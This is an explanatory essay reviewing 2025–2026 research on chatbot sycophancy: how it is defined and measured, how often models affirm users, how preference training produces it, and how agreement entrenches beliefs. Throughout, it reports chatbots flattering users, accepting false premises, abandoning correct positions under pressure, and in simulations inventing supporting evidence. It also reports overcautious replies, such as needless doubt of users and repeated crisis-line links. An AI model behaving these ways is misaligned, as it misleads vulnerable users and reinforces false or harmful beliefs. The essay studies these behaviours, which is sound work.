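Researchers have measured sycophancy in several incompatible ways, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues count replies that endorse the user's action, including actions that most people judge wrong. They exclude replies that neither clearly affirm the action nor clearly decline to affirm it. Ibrahim and colleagues look for active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. ELEPHANT also counts a failure to question how the user has framed the problem. An earlier version of ELEPHANT, *Social Sycophancy* (2025), describes a longboarder who wants to become more fearless after some bad falls and nearly being hit by a car. Replying with confidence tips would mean accepting that the fear is the problem, even though it may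 be keeping the rider alive.

If the boy asks how to stop looking weak and the chatbot gives him tips on posture and eye contact, the reply passes the test of whether it endorses a wrong action, because few people would object to that advice. It also doesn't actively affirm his reasoning, since it never says that he is right. But it accepts his premise that the boys attacked him because he looked weak, so it fails the test of framing. The reply "You're right, they've all turned on you" affirms his view and accepts his framing, but a count of endorsed actions would miss it because he hasn't proposed to do anything. Only the sycophantic reply about the knife fails all three tests.

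Some definitions also count comfort as a fault. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 50 pairs of replies to prompts from ELEPHANT. Both replies in a pair began with the same warm sentence and reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion that the facts supported and the other with flattery. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its framing scorer did much better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but when the researchers varied the style of the replies, it flagged at least 70% of the sound ones in every style. The paper's own scorer flagged none of the sound replies in the pairs and 48 of the flattering ones. The flattery was crude, though ("You are an incredible parent"), and subtler agreement would be harder to catch.

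Cheng, Yu and colleagues say that whether validation is appropriate depends on the context, and they compare models with human advisers instead of treating all validation as an error. A high validation score shows that chatbots offer more comfort than people do, but it can't show on its own that chatbots agree too much.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would rather limit the definition of sycophancy to factual accuracy, which is easier to check, while others want a broad definition or a different one for each setting. Their own test, whether the reply gave up accuracy to please the user, seems the most useful when that user is a distressed teenager. Under this test, a chatbot can be as kind as possible about the attack, but the posture tips still count as a failure. The drawback is that someone has to know what an accurate reply would have been.

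### When a chatbot doubts a true account

Suppose one of the boy's friends had told the attackers which way he walks home, and the others had shared a video of the beating. He might write the same sentence, that all his friends are against him. The reply "You may be reading too much into this" would then be wrong, and he might conclude that there was no point in telling anyone else.

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) analyzes Reddit discussions in which users report both kinds of error. One user described a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT confirmed every suspicion. The user later decided the conflict was imaginary. Another user kept correcting ChatGPT's mistakes, and it repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line.

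If developers judged a chatbot only by how rarely it affirms users, they could make it more likely to doubt users without good reason. Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to write 200 replies with no sympathy, only commands, and to challenge the user's premise wherever possible. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged only 2.5% of them as validating, but by the researchers' own measure, 56.5% failed to respond properly to what the person had shared. One user feared that new coworkers would dismiss them because of their looks, and described people ignoring them and talking to their friends instead. The reply told the user to stop treating appearance as the main explanation, though the model had no more reason to reject that explanation than to accept it.

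Instructing a chatbot to be accurate can also make it cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4% of the conversations designed to provoke them, but its failures in conversations that tested how it handled feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Conversely, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed emotion. But the two goals are compatible. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% with almost no coldness, although Pulipaka's team had tuned those instructions to do well on their own scoring.

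### The case for affirmation

In therapy, validation means conveying to someone that their experience makes sense in its context, according to Pulipaka and colleagues' summary of the psychologist Marsha Linehan's account. The therapist has to understand the experience correctly but doesn't have to endorse every conclusion the patient draws from it. The boy's fear makes sense because older boys did beat him up, and a therapist can tell him so while opposing the knife.

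*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Many users had learned to spot sycophancy. They noticed stock praise such as "Perfect", submitted ideas they knew were bad, asked another chatbot the same question, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed, and one pretended to be a different person.

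By the researchers' estimate, 9.5% of the forum discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10.0% was positive about it or related behaviour. These estimates come from counting words, which is unreliable for sarcastic posts, and people who post about ChatGPT aren't typical of its users. The reasons users gave are more informative. A self-described mental health practitioner praised ChatGPT for telling people in distress that asking for help had taken courage. Another user invoked "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without conditions. Others said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them through a crisis or helped them recognise that someone was abusing them.

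Few critics would object to the practitioner's example, which is encouragement that the person has earned. Rogers's principle is about accepting the person, which a therapist can do while disputing a plan to carry a knife. The users who recognised abuse make the strongest case for agreement, because they needed more than sympathy. Someone whose partner or parent has spent years telling them that they imagine things may need to hear "you're right, that isn't normal" to correct that false belief. A balanced reply about two sides to every story would repeat what the abuser has been saying. But a user whom ChatGPT had wrongly persuaded that a harmless partner was abusive could have written the same grateful comment, and Noshin and colleagues could not tell the two apart.

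Ibrahim and colleagues found experimental evidence that people like to be affirmed. In their study, 500 adults had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. However, the researchers had removed both agreement and validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Nobody could choose a chatbot that comforted them without agreeing, so some people who chose the sycophantic one may have wanted only the comfort.

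### What a model can tell from one side of a story

A boy whose friends betrayed him and a boy who has misread his friends' silence might send a chatbot the same message. Neither a model nor a therapist could distinguish the two from that message alone. But researchers can test whether a model's replies allow for this uncertainty or simply accept the writer's account.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where readers had sided with the writer. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view and gave models each version separately. The models told both narrators they were not at fault in 48% of cases on average. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both people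 requires inconsistent moral judgements.

But each narrator could have left out whatever made them look bad, and a fair-minded person who read the two versions on different days might excuse both. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. Missing details therefore explain part of the result, but the rate was still substantial.

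Models could also ask for more information, or wait for it, but they mostly err by giving in too easily. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, all eight models changed their position whenever a user supplied good evidence. Without special instructions, though, they also gave up a well-supported position under pressure alone in about a third of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. A chatbot would probably, and rightly, agree with the boy if he described the video his friends had shared, but it might also come to agree if he only kept repeating that they all hated him.

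The missing side of the story matters much more for some of his three beliefs than for others. The chatbot can't judge whether his friends have turned against him without knowing what they did, so it should ask. The question of fault depends a little on the missing side. Teenagers who are victims of violence are often perpetrators too, and this boy may have thrown the first punch. If he did, "You did nothing wrong" would be false, although the older boys would still be responsible for what they did to him. The advice about the knife hardly changes. If his friends did betray him, he has more reason to be afraid, but a knife would be just as dangerous.

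## How often chatbots affirm their users, and why

The argument's second premise is that chatbots affirm people's beliefs more than a person would. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested something close to this in the first part of their *Science* study, published in March 2026. Between March and August 2025, they sent thousands of personal problems to 11 language models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and measured how often the replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do. A chatbot that approves of carrying a knife usually accepts the user's reasons for carrying it, although approving of an action isn't quite the same as affirming a belief.

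### Advice questions, Reddit disputes and problematic actions

The researchers took 3,027 requests for personal advice from earlier studies, each with a human answer. They added 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the top-voted verdict was that the writer was in the wrong. They also collected 6,560 sentences from an advice forum in which someone mentions doing, or planning to do, something potentially harmful. About 12% of these concerned self-harm and 3% violence. Harm to a relationship, irresponsible behaviour and rudeness were more common.

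On the advice questions, the models approved far more often than the human advisers did. They sided with the Reddit writers in 51% of cases and approved of the problematic actions in 47%. One Reddit writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. The top commenter explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

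Individual models differed widely. Gemini sided with the Reddit writers least often, at 18%, and the open-weight model Qwen most often, at 79%, according to The Decoder's article on the study, *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

### What the endorsement rate counts

For the advice questions and the problematic actions, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the replies into four groups. A reply could clearly approve of the action, clearly decline to approve of it, approve by implication (for example, by answering the question without commenting on the action), or be neutral or irrelevant. The action endorsement rate uses only the clear replies:

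action endorsement rate = clear approvals ÷ (clear approvals + clear non-approvals)

In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o clearly approved in 577 replies to the advice questions and clearly declined to approve in 55, an approval rate of 91%. The human advisers approved 369 times and declined 574 times, a rate of 39%. Most replies, from both people and models, did neither clearly and are not counted in these rates.

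| Who replied | Clearly approved | Clearly did not approve | Unclear | Action endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 369 (12%) | 574 (19%) | 2,046 (68%) | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 577 (19%) | 55 (2%) | 2,349 (79%) | 91% |
| All 11 models | 8,176 (25%) | 1,052 (3%) | 23,542 (72%) | 87% (average of the models) |

If the unclear replies are included, the models approved in 25% of cases and people in 12%. The gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved no more often than people. It was still reasonable for the researchers to leave the unclear replies out, because two human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when separating only clear approval from clear non-approval, but on 49% when using all four groups. When the researchers also counted implied approval, the models still approved more often than people.

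In these counts, the models differed most from people in how rarely they declined to approve. They declined about a sixth as often as people did, and approved about twice as often. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a bad plan may therefore be more likely to get a list of tips with no objection than enthusiastic support.

According to the study's summary, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans. This is easy to misread because the figure is a difference in percentage points, as the caption to the study's chart makes clear by labelling each model with its distance from the human baseline of 39%. The models' average was 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have given 58%. (The paper gives the difference as 48% in one place and 49% in another, and the preprint's counts work out at 48.)

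The 47% for problematic actions also needs caution, because it counts only replies that took a clear position. More than three-quarters did not. About 10% of all replies clearly approved of the action, and 12% clearly did not. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on just 8% of its replies. There were no human replies for comparison, and each action was described in a single sentence, which often left out the context needed to judge whether approval was wrong. For example, "She begged me to tell her who it was, and so I did" counts as gossip or betrayal, though the speaker may have had good reason to tell her. When two annotators checked a sample, one thought 85% of the sentences described something harmful to affirm, and the other thought 97% did.

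### Reddit voters as a standard

The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so the human approval rate is zero by design, and any model that ever disagreed with the forum would score higher. They also told the models to answer with one of two verdicts, at fault or not at fault. Random answers would have sided with the writers 50% of the time, so the models' average of 51% could reflect poor judgement as easily as sycophancy. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the average rose to 56%.

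The voters are an unusual group because they are strangers who lose nothing by being blunt, on a forum where people go to be judged. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the voters' verdicts may reflect the norms of one population, though the main result held when they used paid online workers as the baseline instead. The human advice in the larger comparison also came mostly from Reddit, and only 39 of the answers came from newspaper-style advice columnists. The Reddit advice was usually the comment with the most votes, which may have been more or less forgiving than the average comment.

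The study shows that models approve more than popular strangers on the internet do. None of the human replies came from a friend of the person asking, so it can't show that models approve more than a fifteen-year-old's best friend would.

The test in which models judge both sides of the same conflict avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't depend on the forum being right. On average, models cleared both sides in 48% of cases, well above the 25% expected from a coin toss, but the results for individual models, from Cheng, Yu and colleagues, varied widely. Claude and Gemini cleared both sides in 15% of cases and GPT-5 in 22%, all below chance, while GPT-4o did so in 40% and several open-weight models in more than 60%. Excessive agreement in this test was therefore mainly a problem with some models, though one of them, GPT-4o, was among the most popular.

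### Comfort, vagueness and accepted premises

Cheng, Yu and colleagues applied ELEPHANT's other three measures to the same 11 models' answers to the same 3,027 advice questions. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided giving clear guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people.

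The validation result is the weakest evidence of a fault, because the scorer also counts ordinary comfort as validation. The framing result is the most relevant to the argument about harmful beliefs, but it also showed the smallest of the three gaps between models and people, because people usually accept the writer's premises too.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues also gave the models 3,777 sentences containing an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. GPT-5 did worst, at about 95%, although OpenAI had said at its release that it had worked to reduce sycophancy. The researchers had no human responses to these sentences for comparison, and they set an arbitrary baseline of 50%. Still, many of the things an unhappy teenager types are similar, in that they state a conclusion about another person without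 saying what happened.

### Have newer models improved?

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies. The closest comparison for their successors is *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, in which Klem and Peters repeated parts of ELEPHANT in April and May 2026. They tested each model through its application programming interface (API), the direct connection that software developers use and most research relies on, and through the consumer website, where the company adds its own standing instructions and other features. The table compares their results for the both-sides test with those of Cheng, Yu and colleagues from 2025.

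| Company | 2025 model, direct access | 2026 model, direct access | 2026 model, consumer website |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

With direct access, two of the four companies' models cleared both sides of blame slightly less often than their predecessors, and two did so more often. The consumer websites matter more for teenagers. The rates on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's websites were about twice as high as with direct access, while the rate on DeepSeek's was lower. If the 2025 websites also had higher rates than direct access, the earlier studies underestimated how often chatbots affirmed ordinary users.

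On its website, ChatGPT also accepted the user's framing in 93% of replies to Reddit writers judged at fault, compared with 63% through direct access. Such percentages are probably too high because GPT-4o judged the replies. Klem and Peters had two people score a sample. Among the replies on which the two agreed, they found accepted framing in 30%, while GPT-4o found it in 52%. A judge that finds accepted framing too often would raise both of ChatGPT's figures, so the difference between them is more reliable than either one. This problem doesn't affect the both-sides test, which doesn't use a judge.

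In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, a user facing a decision, such as how much money to share with someone else, mentioned which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preference than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but one-sidedness has not changed significantly since 2024. Most of the messages were about economic decisions rather than emotional problems, so the results are better evidence of the trend than of how often a chatbot would side with an angry teenager.

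The most recent models also failed often in the 390 conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues designed to provoke sycophancy. Without special instructions, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed in about half the conversations or more. The conversations deliberately put pressure on the models, so failure rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

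Sycophancy rose and then fell across the Google and OpenAI models tested in two studies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, reports an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and had different models write the next reply. About 21% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies were sycophantic, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and about 21% of GPT-5.4's, so the decline after GPT-4o only brought the rate back to its earlier level.

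These tests show no general decline in sycophancy. Some newer models are less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic. The rankings also depend on the test. Gemini 3 Flash had the best results of the four models in the both-sides test, while the later Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst in Pulipaka's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4o scored badly and Gemini well on ELEPHANT, but the reverse on an earlier benchmark of agreement with factual claims. Neither Klem and Peters nor Conlon and Schwardmann collected human replies to the same prompts, so the claim that chatbots affirm users more than people do still rests mainly on tests of models from 2025.

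### How training rewards agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that models would abandon correct answers when users disagreed and repeat users' mistakes. They suggested that training on human preferences was the cause, and this remains the leading explanation.

Preference training begins with people comparing two replies to the same message and choosing the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. If people tend to choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies, the reward model learns to score agreeable replies higher, and the chatbot learns to produce more of them without anyone asking for flattery.

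Cheng, Yu and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in public datasets. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Preferred replies were also more often indirect (58% compared with 54%). Both differences also appeared in 10,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic researchers published for training helpful and harmless assistants, though the gap in validation there was only one percentage point.

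Training can turn differences this small into large ones. Suppose people choose the validating reply 55% of the time when only one of the two validates, which is roughly what the figures for advice would imply if the replies in each pair were unrelated. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would then validate every time, because validating always scores slightly higher. Developers limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of the method, training multiplies the odds of a validating reply by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between the two replies' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. A 55% preference gives a d of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that validated in half its replies before training would validate in 88% afterwards.

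Changing the preferences a model is trained on also changes how often it validates users, which is better evidence of a cause than a pattern in old data. Cheng, Yu and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama-8B, on pairs of replies in which the validating reply was marked as preferred only when human advisers had also validated the person asking. The model's validation rate on advice questions fell from 59 percentage points above the human rate to 12 points below it.

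The same method did not work for framing. The public datasets showed no significant preference for replies that accepted the user's framing, and retraining Llama-8B to stop accepting it made almost no difference on the advice questions. Something other than raters' preferences must explain why models so rarely question a premise. They may learn this from ordinary text, in which people who answer a question usually accept its premise, as the human advisers did 60% of the time. If so, a chatbot stripped of all flattery would still help a boy plan around a mistaken belief that his friends have turned on him.

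### The withdrawn update and what users want

Companies' measures of user satisfaction can push chatbots toward sycophancy, as paid raters can. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers had deliberately trained for sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

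GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update made the problem widely known. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, five months before the update, and it had an endorsement rate of 91% on advice questions. The update that OpenAI withdrew exaggerated behavior that users had already been seeing, mostly without complaint.

It is less clear whether companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots still more agreeable. In the later experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, adults rated sycophantic replies more highly than replies from a chatbot told to disapprove of them, and were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again,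 though the last difference could easily be due to chance. People seem to prefer agreement to criticism, but not to want more agreement than they already get. This would explain why the average has stayed level since 2024. It also means that market pressure alone is unlikely to bring the average down.

All these participants were adults, and most decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were about things like investments and sharing money. A lonely fourteen-year-old might want agreement more than these adults did, or be quicker to find it fake.

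Choices that companies make after training probably matter too. The gap between the consumer websites and direct access suggests that standing instructions to be warm and supportive make a model more agreeable. This would fit the earlier finding that training models to sound warmer made them agree with more false beliefs. But Klem and Peters could not see those instructions, and the websites may also differ in safety filters or in how they route messages between models. They suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony might favour consistent moral judgements in DeepSeek, but this is speculation, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model was so inconsistent through direct access.

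More capable models don't seem to be less sycophantic. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its sycophancy. When Conlon and Schwardmann let three models reason for longer before answering, the share of supporting arguments changed by only a few percentage points.

### Long conversations, memory and personalisation

Most of these measurements use a single message and reply, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot may write hundreds of messages. The chatbot may well agree more as the conversation continues, because its earlier agreement stays in the transcript, and the most likely continuation is often more agreement.

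Cheng, Lee and colleagues had adults discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot. They then had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each point in the same conversations. Both endorsed the user's actions about as often as a chatbot explicitly instructed to treat those actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". These ordinary models therefore kept approving throughout a short conversation, with no sign that they became more critical as users gave more detail.

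The best evidence on much longer conversations is more mixed. Moore, Mock and colleagues used their 18 participants' conversations and varied how many earlier messages a model received before replying. An extra 100 messages increased the share of replies that expressed a personal bond with the user by about 6 percentage points, and the share that encouraged delusions by about 4 points. The effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero.

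That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimate holds constant how sycophantic the chatbot's earlier replies were and so isolates the effect of length. A chatbot that has already agreed with the user fifty times could still go on to agree more than one that has not. The participants were also people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, and their transcripts may have contained so much flattery from the start that extra messages could add little. To settle the question, researchers would need to give a model two versions of the same long conversation, with either agreeable or neutral earlier replies, and compare what it wrote next.

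Stored memory could extend the effect from one conversation to the next. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that his friends have betrayed him, and the program saves this as a fact. The saved note omits his doubts and doesn't show that the betrayal was only his guess. When he asks on Thursday whether to go to a party, the model uses the note to produce its answer. He may take the reply as a fresh opinion, although it is based on what he told the chatbot on Monday.

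This is a plausible mechanism, but the main studies did not test it. Klem and Peters opened a new conversation for every prompt so that earlier ones could not influence the result. There is slightly more evidence on personalisation. Klem and Peters cite a study by Maltbie and Raval in which models' sycophancy varied with the user's apparent identity and was particularly high for users who seemed to be Hispanic. If a model adjusts its agreement to a few clues about who is writing, a profile built up over months gives it far more to adjust to. The adjustment could also go the other way, since a chatbot could use a remembered age or previous crisis to respond more cautiously.

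## How agreement strengthens a belief

Chatbots' excessive agreement does harm only if it changes what users think. People discount praise from a salesman or a doting grandmother, and a teenager may also discount praise from a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant. The argument's third premise, that affirmation strengthens a belief, therefore needs its own evidence. Some comes from mathematical models of how a careful reasoner would respond to a flatterer, and the rest comes from experiments in which several thousand adults talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them.

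### When agreement counts as evidence

Someone's agreement is evidence for a belief only if they would have been less likely to agree if the belief were false. A friend who watched a quarrel and says "you're right, she was horrible to you" provides some evidence because he could have disagreed, while someone who tells everyone they're right provides none.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false:

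odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a girl is 60% sure that her friends have turned against her, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She asks a chatbot, assuming that it agrees with 90% of true beliefs and 30% of false ones, as a perceptive adviser might. Each time it agrees, her odds triple, so after three agreements they are 40.5 to 1 and she is about 98% sure. But if the chatbot actually agrees with 80% of false beliefs, each agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.125, and after three she should be about 68% sure.

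| Agreements so far | Her confidence | Confidence the evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One | 82% | 63% |
| Two | 93% | 65% |
| Three | 98% | 68% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that she can reason correctly at every step and still go badly wrong because she underestimates how often the chatbot agrees with false beliefs. On her assumptions, it would agree with a false belief three times in a row less than 3% of the time, so three agreements seem conclusive. The real chatbot would do this about half the time.

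The calculation also assumes that the three agreements are independent, as if she had asked three advisers who had never spoken to each other. Agreements within a single conversation are not independent, because the earlier ones are part of the transcript the chatbot responds to. If the second and third agreements followed from the first, all three would justify only 63% confidence.

If she understood the same chatbot perfectly, she would take its objections much more seriously than its approval, which would barely affect her confidence. The chatbot objects to 10% of true beliefs and 20% of false ones, so an objection should halve her odds and lower her confidence from 60% to 43%.

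### Certainty without progress

A troubled user usually offers the chatbot a theory ("they've all turned on me") and receives material that fits it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse how this affects someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know the material was chosen to fit the theory. An unbiased adviser would report what is happening in the world, whatever the user's theory, and over many reports the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic adviser picks examples we would expect if the theory were true. The user treats them as new evidence and becomes more confident, even if she is unbiased and has no desire to be right.

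Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations bring users as a group no closer to the truth. For example, if a hundred girls are each 60% sure that their friends are hostile, about 60 of them tell the chatbot so, while the other 40 say that their friends are probably just busy. The chatbot gives each girl examples that support what she said. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60 girls become certain of the hostility and 40 become certain of the opposite, whatever their friends really think, so the average belief is still 60%.

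To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 adults a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them more sequences, and in each of three rounds they gave their best guess and how confident they were in it, from 0 to 100. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but disproves the guess.

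| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. Participants therefore seem to have been held back less by praise than by seeing only examples that didn't contradict their guesses.

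Most of the difference in confidence came from people who saw random sequences becoming less confident. Their confidence fell by 57 points because the sequences showed them that their guesses were wrong, while the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only 5 points. The 57-point figure is the least reliable, since 16% of that group never gave a final rating. The confirming chatbots mainly kept people from the correction that random sequences would have given them, and did little to raise their confidence.

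Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their result may not carry over to beliefs people care about, since people have nothing at stake in a number puzzle. A girl who has known her friends for years has much more evidence than someone looking at 2-4-6, so a few replies may affect her belief less. But nobody can show her a random sample of what her friends think, so she is also less likely to see a counterexample like 2-8-14.

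Three rounds are too few to show the effect of a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true and a false belief. In each round, she says which way she leans, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply passes on one of two available facts at random, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. A sycophantic reply gives whichever evidence best supports what she has just said, and invents it if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false belief.

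False certainty almost never arose with an impartial chatbot. It arose significantly more often when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, because a selection of true facts can also mislead. A chatbot that repeated only true events from a girl's own account, such as the unanswered message and the party nobody mentioned, could still strengthen her belief.

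Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to judge from its replies how sycophantic it was. She was misled far less often than an unsuspecting user. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to ignore it, so moderate sycophancy is the most dangerous kind for a wary user. She also found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up.

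The simulation shows that a user can become certain of something false without being foolish, but not how often this happens. The simulated user also has no other source of information. A real girl goes to school on Monday and sees whether anyone sits with her, which should correct a false belief unless she is already so convinced that she avoids her friends. The same process can happen without a computer. Chandra and colleagues compare it to "co-rumination", in which adolescent friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

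### One-sided facts and stronger opinions

When chatbots agree with someone, they usually also supply reasons, and a good reason can persuade someone who would see through praise. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both praise and reasons in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers three experiments on political opinions with a total of 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

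In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the views of one group and to question those of another. A third group talked about gun control with the default GPT-4o, and a fourth talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

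Talking to the sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking to the disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds which side to take.

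In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some of the sycophantic chatbots offered facts that supported the participant's opinion, while others only validated it. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making opinions more extreme and certain, and the validation was mainly responsible for people's enjoyment of the conversation. This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. It is also encouraging for the use of chatbots to comfort teenagers, because it suggests that a chatbot can be warm without entrenching a belief, as long as it doesn't argue the user's case.

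These findings about politics may not apply to private troubles, though. A chatbot can draw on facts about gun control, but it has none about a particular boy's friends, so it can only interpret his story, for example by saying that people often go quiet when they feel guilty. The experiments don't show whether an interpretation like this strengthens a belief as much as a statistic does. The finding about self-ratings is also hard to apply to a boy who thinks he deserved a beating, since agreeing with him would confirm his low opinion of himself.

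The evidence on confidence is less consistent than the evidence on opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports user studies in which people discussed their opinions with chatbots that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. The type of chatbot affected how far their opinions moved. Their confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but the differences between chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. Talking a subject through may make people surer of themselves whether or not the chatbot flatters them.

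### Quarrels with other people

The *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues includes the experiments closest to what a teenager might confide in a chatbot. The first part of the study measured how often models approve of what users do. The researchers then ran three further experiments to test how that approval affected 2,405 American adults.

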